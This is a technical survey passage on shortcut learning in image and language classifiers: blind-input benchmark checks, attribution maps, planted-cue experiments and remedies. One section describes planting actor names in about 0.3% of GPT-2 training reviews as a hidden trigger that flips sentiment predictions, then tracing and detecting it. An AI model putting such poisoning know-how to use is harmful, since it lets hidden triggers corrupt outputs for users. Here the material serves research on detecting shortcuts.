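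Removing the questions that one model can answer from the options alone also does little to stop a better model from answering the rest that way. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. Shown only the options, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the correct one 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After Ovcharov removed the questions that it could often answer this way, it scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128. GPT-5.6, which was not used to select the questions, still scored 51.5% on them.

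A model that favors one answer position can appear to be using a cue, so Ovcharov moved the correct option through all four positions. Llama 3.1 8B had scored 29.2%, apparently above chance, because it answered A on 92% of the questions and A was correct slightly more often than the other letters. GPT-5.6 still scored 26.5 points above chance after this correction.

In many of these questions, only one option reads like real law. One wrong option, for instance, allows a child under 14 to perform "various" everyday transactions, where the law allows "minor" ones. Recognizing the right wording takes legal knowledge, but not the ability to apply it to the question. A second legal benchmark, LEXam, showed no such effect. Its options are references such as "i and iii", which mean nothing without the question.

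MMMU-Pro seems to have the same weakness as the Ukrainian examination. Its makers first deleted the MMMU questions that text-only models of the time could answer. Asadi and colleagues reported that three newer models still answered 45% to 50% of its four-option questions without the images.

### Results from late 2026

Newer benchmarks vary widely in how many questions models can answer without the image. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 scientific questions and found an average accuracy of 35.5% with images and 21.0% without. The models' answers mentioned that an image was missing in only 9.2% of cases. *HumanVQA* (2026), a November study with 960 questions, found accuracies from 57% to 94% with the image and from 49% to 60% without it. GPT-6 Luna fell from 88.4% to 54.3%.

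*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports the clearest example of a benchmark passing this check. Its 522 tasks ask for intuitive judgments about images and videos, such as which side of a player a puck went past. Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra attempted each task three times. It passed 67 tasks at least once, but only 4 on all three attempts. If 77 of the tasks had been coin tosses, we'd expect it to pass about 67 at least once and about 10 every time, so luck can account for nearly all of these passes. Repeating the test is an easy way to distinguish lucky guesses from a cue in the remaining text, which should lead to the right answer consistently.

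Removing one part of a benchmark item can lower a model's score more than removing another. In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about Polish culture and language, removing either the image or the question. For multiple-choice questions, they gave credit only if the model chose the correct answer in every rotation of the options, so random guessing would score 0.4%. The results below are for their best model, Qwen3.5-397B in its reasoning mode.

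| Type of question | Everything shown | No image | No question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 65.9% | 29.1% | 56.0% |
| Yes or no | 83.9% | 54.2% | 51.5% |
| Open | 64.5% | 12.1% | 0.0% |

The model lost only about 10 points on multiple choice when the question was removed. This isn't necessarily a fault in the benchmark, since anyone who sees a photograph of a castle and four castles as options can work out the question. But some options may be implausible given the picture, whatever the question, and the score alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

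### What a model does when it has the image

Suppose a model still answers 70% of the questions it could answer with images after the images are removed. It may have used the image whenever it had one and relied on the text alone only when it had to, so this result doesn't show that it ignored the image in 70% of its ordinary answers. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that an answer alone doesn't show whether the model relied on the image. Comparing answers with and without the image gives only indirect evidence, since they will also match when the image confirms what the text suggests.

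In language inference, models use the premise more than the hypothesis-only results had suggested. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) took examples that a hypothesis-only model had labelled correctly and edited the premise so that a different label became correct. Suppose workers often wrote "The man is asleep" when asked for a false statement. A hypothesis-only model will label it a contradiction, but if the new premise describes a man snoring on a bench, the right answer is that the premise implies it. Models trained on both sentences could follow the edited premise even when the hypothesis strongly suggested the old label. A 2023 follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, found more mixed results, with reliance on part of the input varying by task and dataset.

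Some models do ignore the image. *NepOOC-M* (2026) trained a model to detect misleading captions on Nepali news images, then swapped the test images between examples or replaced them with black ones. At most 1 of the 228 predictions changed in any run. This is much stronger evidence than a blind score, because the model still receives a full input and only the image differs. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) similarly recommends moving one cue while leaving the real evidence unchanged, so any change in the answer must come from the cue.

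Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training may leave a model free to ignore images. Let A be the answer, V the image and Q the question. The loss here is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. They prove that the best model that ignores the image exceeds the lowest possible loss by exactly

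H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q).

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, and the second is the uncertainty that remains given the image as well. Their difference is the information the image adds.

Suppose the image always determines the answer to a yes-or-no question. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely given the wording, ignoring the image increases the loss by 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If the wording makes "yes" 90% likely, the increase is 0.33, and at 99% it is 0.06. As with the tied rules described earlier, more data of the same kind won't make these increases larger.

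The image's contribution varies greatly between subject areas. In the ten areas that Ahmed and colleagues studied, from chest X-rays to scanned documents, at least one of five models could answer 46% of the questions correctly without the image. Adding the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 points, depending on the area.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, argue that judging a question requires examining both its content and the models' answers. A picture may clearly show the colour of a pavement, but the wording and options may favour grey so strongly that models can answer without the image. Models that are bad at reading charts may fail a question even though its chart contains the answer. The method therefore combines an estimate of where the evidence lies with models' results when they are given the text, the image, both or neither.

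### Cues that the test misses

A low score without the image doesn't prove that a benchmark is clean. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding one code word to each premise in SNLI and another to each hypothesis. Together, the two code words determined the label. For example, A with B meant "entailment", A with D meant "neutral" and A with F meant "contradiction". Each code word appeared equally often with all three labels, so it was no help to a model that read only one of the sentences, but a model that read both could get every answer right without understanding either.

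They also found a natural example in SNLI. A model that read only the hypotheses scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, so the model could solve 15% of the examples that had seemed to need the full premise. In one case, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". The most similar training examples included children smiling at a camera, all labelled as contradictions. The model needed only "camera" and the hypothesis to answer correctly, but it needed both.

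More basically, an image-free test can't show whether a classifier relied on a cue in the image. If a photograph of a skin lesion also contains a ruler, removing the photograph removes both, so accuracy will fall to chance whichever one the classifier relied on. The investigator also has to run separate tests that remove other parts of the input. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) did this for benchmarks that test whether a model recognizes unanswerable questions. They trained one small classifier on the text of each question and another on the image to predict whether the question was answerable.

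On the MM-UPD benchmark, the text alone gave 90.2% accuracy and the image alone 54.4%. On TUBench, the image classifier reached 99.7% on one type of question. TUBench's unanswerable questions about tables were created by blanking out cells, and the blank cells revealed the answer. A test that removed only the images would have missed this cue.

He and Chen then built their own benchmark, discarding candidate questions whose text revealed whether they were answerable. On the remaining questions, both classifiers scored about 48%, no better than guessing. But the classifiers used to filter and check the questions both relied on internal representations from the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Given what happened with the Ukrainian examination, the near-chance score for text needs to be confirmed with a stronger model.

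## Checking attribution maps for unintended cues

An attribution map scores each pixel's contribution to a classifier's output and displays the scores as a heatmap over the image. The saliency maps in the skin-cancer study were of this kind. If the map for a skin-lesion photograph is brightest on a ruler, an engineer has reason to suspect that the classifier relied on the ruler, whereas removing the whole photograph can't show which part mattered. Computing a map is much faster than searching for a sufficient input subset, so an engineer can make one for every image in a dataset.

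### How a map exposed the horse tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tags in the PASCAL VOC horse pictures with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP takes the model's score for a class and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until it has divided the whole score among the pixels. Each unit hands its share to the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions:

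R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

Here R_j is the share unit j holds, and z_ij is the amount unit i contributed to unit j. If a unit holds 8 points and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive 6 and 2 points.

The researchers applied LRP to a neural network and a classifier of the older type described earlier, both of which did well on the test set. On the same horse picture, the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where the tag was. Nobody had noticed the tags before, although the dataset was a popular benchmark.

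They then cut the tag out of the pictures. This weakened the older classifier's evidence for "horse" but left the neural network's output virtually unchanged. The comparison matters because a cut can disturb any classifier, but this one noticeably affected only the classifier whose map had highlighted the tag.

### Sorting maps into groups

Looking through thousands of maps one at a time is slow, and a cue that appears in a few pictures is easy to miss. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps:

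1. Compute a map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size.
3. Link each map to the ones most like it and use spectral clustering, a standard technique, to divide the resulting network of links into groups.
4. Check how distinct the groups are. The clustering produces an ordered list of numbers (eigenvalues), and a large jump between neighbours in the list indicates well-separated groups.

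A person then looks at each group and decides whether the highlighted regions are proper evidence. For the horse pictures, SpRAy found four groups. In one, the maps highlighted a horse and rider, and in another they highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, they highlighted the source tag, with portrait pictures in one group and landscape pictures in the other.

SpRAy also found a cue that the researchers had missed when they inspected the neural network's maps by hand. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded non-square ones at the borders. On aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

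### The watermark experiment

A bright region on a map could mean that the model learned to use that region as evidence, or merely that the region is conspicuous. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish these two explanations. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the 80/20 version, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the 50/50 version it appeared on half of each, and in the third version on none. They trained networks on each version and tested them on new pictures from all three.

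They measured performance by AUROC, the AUC described earlier. Here it is how often a random dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture, which the table gives as a percentage.

| Training pictures | Tested on 80/20 | Tested on 50/50 | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| 50/50 | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

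Like the ruler rule, the 80/20 networks did best on pictures like those they had trained on, but they lost 13 points when the watermark stopped predicting the class.

The watermark was a weaker cue than the animal. In 64% of dog-and-cat pairs from the 80/20 version, only the dog has a watermark, and in another 32%, both pictures or neither have one. AUROC counts half of these ties as correct, so a rule based only on the watermark would have an AUROC of 80. Networks trained without watermarks reached almost 90 from the animals alone, so the 80/20 networks probably gained their extra points by combining both cues.

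These networks did better with no watermarks at all than with watermarks on half of each class. This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Removing every watermark should lower the "dog" scores of all the pictures together, which changes the order little, but watermarking a random half of each class raises the scores of some cats above those of some dogs.

Clark and colleagues then computed maps with five methods for the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of a watermark pixel by the average importance of a pixel in the whole picture, so a value of 2 means that watermark pixels got twice the average importance. The table shows the results for watermarked pictures, averaged over cats and dogs. The last row is an edge-detection filter, which responds to sharp changes in brightness and doesn't use the network.

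| Method | 80/20 networks | 50/50 networks | Networks trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP (ε version) | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP (αβ version) | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

All five methods gave the watermark the most importance in the networks trained without it. The 80/20 and 50/50 networks differed in the expected direction, but that difference accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variation in the ratio, while the presence of the watermark in the picture accounted for 45% to 67%. An engineer with a single network and its maps could not have told whether the network relied on the watermark.

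The maps also depended on how the pictures' colours were coded as numbers. When the researchers reversed the code, so that high numbers meant dark pixels, the networks learned equally well, but Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark.

In a second study, the cue was the overall brightness of photographs of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods attributed more importance to lightness in brighter pictures, whatever the network had learned. The fifth, deconvolution, responded to the change in brightness only in networks for which brightness had predicted the class.

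Some of the importance that attribution maps assign to the watermark may be accurate even where the watermark doesn't predict the class. Suppose a watermark brightens part of a dog's ear. A network can recover the ear's true brightness by estimating the watermark from nearby pixels and subtracting it. Those pixels then affect the output, although they contain no information about whether the animal is a cat or a dog. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. The watermark also affected the networks trained without watermarks, but because it was unfamiliar. Their AUROC fell from 89.8 to 87.1 on the 50/50 pictures. A map can therefore show correctly that a region influenced the output and still mislead someone who takes the region for a learned cue.

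Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how conspicuous a feature is. Their evidence supports this well for their own networks, but they tested only one simple design and used the methods' default settings. They also ignored whether a pixel counted for or against a class, and that information might have helped to distinguish the networks. And conspicuousness can't fully explain the horse case, in which two classifiers produced very different maps of the same picture.

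### Cues that nobody suspects

An engineer who suspects a watermark can look for it on the map. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether maps also help an engineer who suspects nothing. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on pictures of dog breeds, and planted a cue in one class, either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network had learned the cue, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of its answers switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue.

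They compared maps from four attribution methods with an ideal map that highlighted only the cue. They used a standard measure of visual similarity, on which they regard values above 0.75 as high. For dog pictures with the tag, the similarity was 0.71 to 0.88 in networks that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 in networks that did not. The maps distinguished the networks somewhat better on hand X-rays, where the similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 in networks that relied on the cue and 0.46 to 0.61 in networks that did not. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

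Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings for a classifier that relied on a planted cue were:

| What participants saw | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
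| Attribution maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

The attribution maps made participants more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. Only concept scores led them to reject it, and only when they knew what to look for. TCAV, which produces these scores, measures how strongly a network responds to a concept that the user defines with examples, so someone has to think of the cue before TCAV can test for it.

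*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task and argues that some may be effective at revealing unknown cues.

SpRAy doesn't require users to specify a cue in advance, which could make it better suited to unknown cues. Delzer and Bender tested it under difficult but realistic conditions, on nine versions of five image datasets. Eight versions had only 1,000 images each, and the cue was so closely tied to the class that the smallest groups had ten images. One task was to judge the brightness of a small square when the background brightness usually indicated the correct answer. The network scored 97.5% on validation images with the same correlation and 51.1% on test images without it.

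SpRAy produced usable labels for the cue in five of the nine versions. The labels were nearly perfect when the cue was background brightness but much worse otherwise. In a set of smiling and unsmiling faces, where the cue was a bold or faint watermark, SpRAy put 30 images in one of the rare groups, but only 6 belonged there. It sometimes grouped images by an accidental feature, such as a black bar across some tissue samples. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers had to draw the groups by hand after trying many settings. They knew which cue they were looking for and doubt that someone who didn't know it could get the same results.

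They had more success with counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which needs no cue labels. For each image, a generative model makes a slightly altered copy that changes the classifier's prediction. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the classifier reacted to something that shouldn't matter, and the altered image goes into the training set with its original label.

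Delzer and Bender scored each corrected network by its average accuracy over the four combinations of class and cue. CFKD had the highest score in six of the nine versions, even though its four competitors had the true cue labels. It raised the score from 51.1% to 94.5% on the squares and from 51.3% to 79.6% on the faces, but made no difference on one version of the tissue images. The researchers used a network trained on unbiased data as the teacher, in place of a human expert. An engineer with this problem would not have such a network. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors, so a test by another group would be useful.

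### Looking inside the network

Other methods look for the cue in a network's internal units. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, studied coloured patches that appear in nearly half of the benign images in a skin-lesion dataset and in none of the malignant ones. They made a heatmap for each unit in the network's last layer before classification and measured how much of the highlighted area fell on the patch. Averaged over 50 images, this share ranged from 0 to 0.8 across units. Units with a high share consistently highlighted the patch, units with a low share highlighted the lesion, and those in between switched between the two.

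The network, a ResNet18, correctly classified 57% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 37% of those with a patch inserted. When the researchers disconnected the units that scored above 0.7, it still classified only 40% of the patched lesions correctly, so much of the information about the patch must have reached the classification through other units. The score also requires an outline of the patch in each image, so it works only for cues that are already known. Because the score relies on heatmaps, it may also be vulnerable to the problem that Clark and colleagues found.

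The SemanticLens study found a unit that responds to measurement scale bars. It needed no such outlines because it labelled the units automatically, so an engineer could notice an unexpected label without having suspected the cue.

Researchers can trace a cue in a language model by swapping internal signals. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They planted one actor's name in a few positive training reviews and another's in a few negative ones, about 0.3% of the training set. Replacing the original names in positive test reviews with the "negative" actor's name lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%. Using the "positive" actor's name in negative test reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%.

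To find which parts of the model were responsible, the researchers ran it on a review with the planted name and again with a random name, then replaced one part's output in the first run with its output from the second. If the answer changed, that part had helped transmit the name's effect. The important parts were the first layer's lookup stage, which seems to retrieve information about the name, and a few attention heads near the end, which carry information between words.

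As a check, Eshuijs and colleagues transferred only the signals along this route from a run with the "negative" actor's name into a run with a random name. This reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy that the name caused on positive reviews. Switching off the heads also greatly reduced the effect of the names. The researchers used the finding to build a detector that traces the heads' early decisions back to particular words, and they report that it is effective at finding shortcuts.

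### Testing what a map suggests

An attribution map doesn't have to prove anything to be useful. It can suggest a cue for an experiment to test, as it did with the horse tag. The check has two steps:

1. Find a candidate. Look through the maps, or groups of similar maps, for a highlighted region that shouldn't matter. For a cue that is already under suspicion, Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain it and computing the map for the class that it predicts.
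2. Change the candidate and leave the rest of the image alone. Remove it from images that have it, add it to images from other classes, and see whether the model's answers change.

If a classifier relies on a cue, pasting that cue into a picture should move its answers towards the class that the cue predicted in training, in this case from "cat" to "dog". A change in answers alone doesn't show this reliance, because pasting in anything unfamiliar may disrupt a classifier, as the watermark did to the networks trained without it. A useful control is to paste in a mark of similar size and brightness that never predicted any class.

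This second step can distinguish networks whose maps look alike. For example, the 80/20 and 50/50 networks had similar maps, but breaking the link between watermark and class distinguished them.

The check is much better at dismissing false alarms than at preventing missed cues. If a map highlights a harmless watermark, the engineer spends an afternoon editing pictures to rule it out. But the engineer won't edit any pictures when nothing on the map looks suspicious. That can happen with a blurred background, and it is likely with a meaningless pattern, because a scatter of important pixels looks much like the noise in an ordinary map.

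## Deciding whether an unintended cue is a fault, and reducing reliance on it

An experiment can show that a classifier relies on a cue its designers did not intend, but someone still has to decide whether that is a fault. Under the definition of overinterpretation, it is a fault if the cue makes no sense to a person. Another standard is whether the cue will still predict the label where people use the classifier. The same cue can be a fault by one standard and not by the other.

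### Predictive patterns that people can't see

The main objection to the human standard is that some patterns are invisible to people but still predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found such patterns by studying adversarial examples. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let f(x) be a feature of the image x, scaled so that its average is zero. They define two properties:

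- useful: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ
- robustly useful: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

Here E is the average over the distribution, δ is any change to the image within a fixed limit, and ρ and γ are positive numbers. A non-robust feature is useful, but not when an adversary chooses δ. If the limit is too small for people to notice the change, they can't be using that feature, because such a change would reverse it.

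To test whether such features predict labels, the researchers altered CIFAR-10 training images imperceptibly until a trained network put them in a different class, and then labelled them with that class. In one version each class had a fixed substitute, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat", and the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images scored 43.7% on ordinary test images with correct labels, compared with 10% for guessing. If it had learned to link the visible features of dogs with the label "cat", it would have called ordinary dogs "cats", so its success must have come from the invisible patterns. A network trained with randomly chosen substitutes scored 63.3%, although visible features may have helped slightly.

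This is better evidence for predictive but meaningless patterns than the retraining experiment on selected pixels, because the test images were unmodified and couldn't encode another network's answers.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful non-robust features are. They trained networks on images with only robust or only non-robust features, using four training methods, three of which first learn from images without labels. They compared each network's accuracy with what the same method achieved on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. With the least successful method, networks kept 79% of that accuracy on robust features and 31% on non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. But their standard is stricter than a classifier needs. For a hospital that trains on labelled images,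 a pattern only has to predict the label, even if other training methods can't use it.

Some adversarial examples may not involve predictive patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that exploit features of the data from those that exploit flaws in a particular network.

In a more troubling case, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, 2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, a task that experts generally consider impossible. On X-rays from outside the training data, the networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and combining age, sex, disease and body build gave at most 0.65. Removing bone-density information made little difference, and the networks usually did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the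 whole. The researchers did not identify the pattern the networks used.

### Signal, noise and artifacts

A pattern that predicts the label may still come from how an instrument or a network processes the world. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that such artifacts need their own theory because they are neither random noise nor simply features of the object. For example, a viewer can use a lens flare in a photograph to infer where the light came from, but the flare's shape depends partly on the lens, and the viewer would be wrong to take it for an object in the scene.

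Buckner doesn't want scientists to discard every pattern they can't see. Some birds perceive an extra range of colours, so plumage that looks dull to us can contain real contrasts that are obvious to them. Artifacts can also be useful once people understand them. The changing pitch of a passing train's horn can mislead a listener into thinking the horn itself has changed, but weather forecasters use the same Doppler effect to measure speed.

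There is some reason to suspect artifacts in the experiment with substituted labels. According to Buckner, Eric Wallace objected that the second network had acquired what the first had learned from correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but replied that only non-robust features could have carried that information. Their reply supports the claim that these features predict labels, but leaves open how far the features depend on the way networks process images.

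Buckner proposes classifying these features, identifying which network designs produce them, and checking whether very different methods find the same ones. In his preprint, he also suggests intervening on a feature to see whether anything else changes. In a simple version of the comparison between methods, a second ResNet18 misclassified most of the CIFAR-10 pixel subsets from the first. That makes the subsets more suspect than the X-ray pattern, which networks could use across several datasets.

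### Why it helps to recognize the evidence

The best argument for the human standard is that people can foresee failures only if they know what a model relies on. MIT EECS gives the example of a self-driving car that recognizes stop signs. If the smallest part of the image sufficient for recognition were a tree branch, an engineer could predict that the car might stop at branches, but if it were a scatter of specks, the engineer could not predict where the car might wrongly stop.

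Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, describe a case in which someone had to recognize the fault. A model meant to help prioritize care for pneumonia patients had learned that those with asthma were less likely to return to hospital. These patients were actually at greater risk, but had received better care. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed that care, it could withhold the treatment that had made the prediction true. Records from other hospitals with the same practice would have confirmed the pattern, but doctors could see the danger because they knew what asthma was.

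However, people may not notice the problem even when they can recognize the cue. The source tags on the horse pictures were legible, yet they went unnoticed in a popular benchmark. Being able to recognize a cue, such as a ruler, also doesn't show that it is reliable.

### Whether the cue will keep predicting the label

The alternative test asks whether the link between cue and label will hold where the model is used. It gives different answers from the human standard for three cues:

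| Cue | Does it make sense to a person? | Will it predict the label elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler beside a lesion | Yes, as a sign that a doctor was worried | Only where staff mainly measure suspicious lesions |
| Pixel at the border | No | Possibly, if it shows sky behind an aeroplane; probably not, if software added it as padding |
| Tissue texture that pathologists can't see | No | Probably, if the tumour causes it; probably not, if one laboratory's stain does |

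The human standard rules out the pixel and the texture regardless of their causes. The second test depends on those causes, which an investigator can sometimes separate by experiment. For instance, two laboratories could stain samples of the same tissue. If the texture appears in only one laboratory's images, the tumour alone doesn't produce it. Delzer and Bender note that networks have in fact "detected" cancer from staining patterns specific to a scanner or laboratory.

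Two studies of race prediction show why a cue's visibility is a poor guide to its reliability. The pattern in X-rays worked across datasets. But *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race prediction from heart ultrasound videos did not carry over well between institutions, although age and sex prediction did. Its experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differed between the groups.

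Even a stable pattern can be harmful. A network trained to diagnose disease could infer race from the X-ray pattern and then use race to predict the diagnosis. The link between the pattern and race may hold everywhere while the link between race and diagnosis reflects unequal care. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work in which chest X-ray models more often wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy. They consider the ability to predict race a serious risk because doctors can't see when a model is using it. A hospital might reasonably reject such a cue even if it improved average accuracy at every site.

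Researchers use several standards to decide whether a cue is a fault. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) examined 287 papers on unwanted correlations. They found that 44% judged a correlation by whether it generalizes, 36% by whether it is relevant to the task, 28% by whether it causes harm and 18% by whether a person would use it. Many papers used more than one standard. Only 4% used a causal definition. A cue can be dependable without causing what it predicts. For example, the brightness of the night can predict the range of the tide because both depend on the phase of the moon.

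Bell and Wang criticize both standards. Human perception varies between cultures, so "what a person would use" has no single answer. Researchers who require a correlation to generalize rarely specify where, although no correlation can hold in every possible dataset. The second problem is easier to fix, because a hospital can name the clinics and equipment it has in mind.

For that reason, the stability of a cue's link to the label is the better test of whether the cue is a fault. Whether people recognize the cue is more useful for deciding how much testing the model needs. A dermatologist can list cases where rulers won't predict cancer, such as photographs that patients take at home. Nobody can make that list for an unexplained pixel pattern, so the engineer has to test more widely and can trust the results only in conditions similar to those tested.

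### Why remedies for overfitting leave the cue in place

More data from the same source weakens chance patterns but not valid cues. Suppose a blue speck appears in half of all photographs and has nothing to do with cancer. With 50 malignant and 50 benign training images, the speck's frequency typically differs between the classes by about 10 percentage points by chance. With 5,000 images in each class, the typical difference is about one point. For the ruler in the original example, the difference stays at about 80 points however many images the engineer collects.

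Other standard remedies have the same limitation. Early stopping won't prevent a network from using the ruler, because using it lowers held-out error. Penalties on complicated fits may even increase reliance on the ruler, because it is a simpler feature than a lesion's appearance. Delzer and Bender note that networks already tend to rely on simple features when several are available.

### Ensembles and input dropout

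Carter and colleagues recommend two remedies that don't require identifying the cue. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, here five ResNet18s trained from different random starting values. Input dropout sets each pixel to zero with 20% probability, in both training and testing. The accuracies below come from their main results and supplement.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | Corrupted images (CIFAR-10-C) | Newer photographs (CIFAR-10.1) |
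|---|---|---|---|
| Single ResNet18 | 95.17% | 75.08% | 88.89% |
| Ensemble of five | 96.07% | 77.00% | 90.30% |
| ResNet18 with input dropout | 94.15% | 80.35% | 86.28% |

The ensemble did better on all three tests, but ensembles usually improve accuracy whether or not their members overinterpret. If all five networks had learned the ruler rule, their average would follow it too.

Input dropout raised accuracy on corrupted images by 5.3 points, but lowered it by one point on the original test and by 2.6 points on the newer photographs. The other two network designs also did worse on the newer photographs, by 2.1 points for ResNet20 and 5.2 for VGG16, so the drop is unlikely to be specific to one design.

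The gain on corrupted images may simply come from the training, since a network trained with a fifth of the pixels missing should handle noise and other damage better, whatever evidence it uses. The fall on CIFAR-10.1 could have more than one cause. Its photographs came from the same collection as CIFAR-10, so cues in the original dataset probably still work there, and a network that stopped using them could lose accuracy. But having a fifth less of each image to work with could also lower accuracy. Neither result shows whether dropout reduced overinterpretation. A test that changed only the suspected evidence, for example by swapping backgrounds, would be more informative.

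Carter and colleagues conclude that both remedies reduce overinterpretation, mainly because the remedies enlarged the sufficient input subsets. They reason that people recognize more images when they see more of the pixels, so larger subsets should contain more meaningful evidence. But their volunteers saw different numbers of pixels chosen for single networks, not the subsets that an ensemble needed.

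An ensemble can need more pixels than its members without using better ones. If each of five members responds to its own 25 pixels and ignores those the others use, showing one member's pixels raises the average score by only a fifth as much as it raises that member's score. The ensemble may therefore need pixels from several members to reach the threshold. Carter and colleagues' examples fit this account, since the ensemble's subsets drew on those of its members. Five separate subsets of 2.5% would cover only 12.5% of the image, and volunteers recognized only 40% of images even with 30% of the pixels visible.

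Calibration also complicates this measure. Carter and colleagues' method divides a network's scores by a constant, which changes its confidence but none of its predictions. Yet the average subsets were larger after calibration, although they came from fewer images. For this reason, Carter and colleagues otherwise avoid comparing subset sizes between networks, but they rely on such a comparison to judge the remedies. A sounder check would match the classifiers' confidence and then test whether people recognize more in the new subsets.

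### Changing the training data

Once the cue is known, the most direct remedy is to change the data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. In the ruler example, 10,000 photographs include 4,500 of malignant lesions with a ruler, 500 of malignant lesions without one, 500 of benign lesions with one and 4,500 of benign lesions without one. An engineer could keep 500 from each group. Rulers would then appear in half of each class and predict nothing, so the best rule would rely on the lesion. That rule would be 85% accurate at both the original clinic and the new one, compared with 90% and 50% for the ruler rule.

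This discards four-fifths of the data. If rulers appeared in 99% of malignant photographs and 1% of benign ones, only 200 photographs would remain. Giving more weight to the rare groups (malignant lesions without rulers and benign lesions with them) avoids discarding images, but the network still has to learn from the same few examples of those groups. More data from the same clinic does help at this point, because it adds examples of both.

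A recent benchmark suggests that rebalancing is hard to improve on. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared it with methods that try to separate a network's information about the cue from its information about the label. In one experiment the cue was the writing style of handwritten digits, and the test data reversed the link between style and digit. The methods improved on ordinary training by about 3% to 10%. Only one of the combinations with rebalancing did better than rebalancing alone, although the researchers knew what the cue was.

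Collecting images under controlled conditions can remove cues that nobody has identified. MIT EECS suggests photographing objects against uninformative backgrounds. That would remove any background pattern, recognizable or not, but not a misleading texture on the object itself. As with the benchmark pruning described earlier, the engineer would also have to check that the change hadn't introduced a new cue.

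### Training with marked regions

Instead of changing the images, a person can mark the regions that a network should ignore. Ross and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = λ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)²

A_nd is 1 if someone has marked pixel d of image n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and p_nk is the network's probability for class k. The derivative measures how a slight change to the pixel affects the outputs. Training therefore discourages sensitivity to the marked pixels, and λ controls how strongly.

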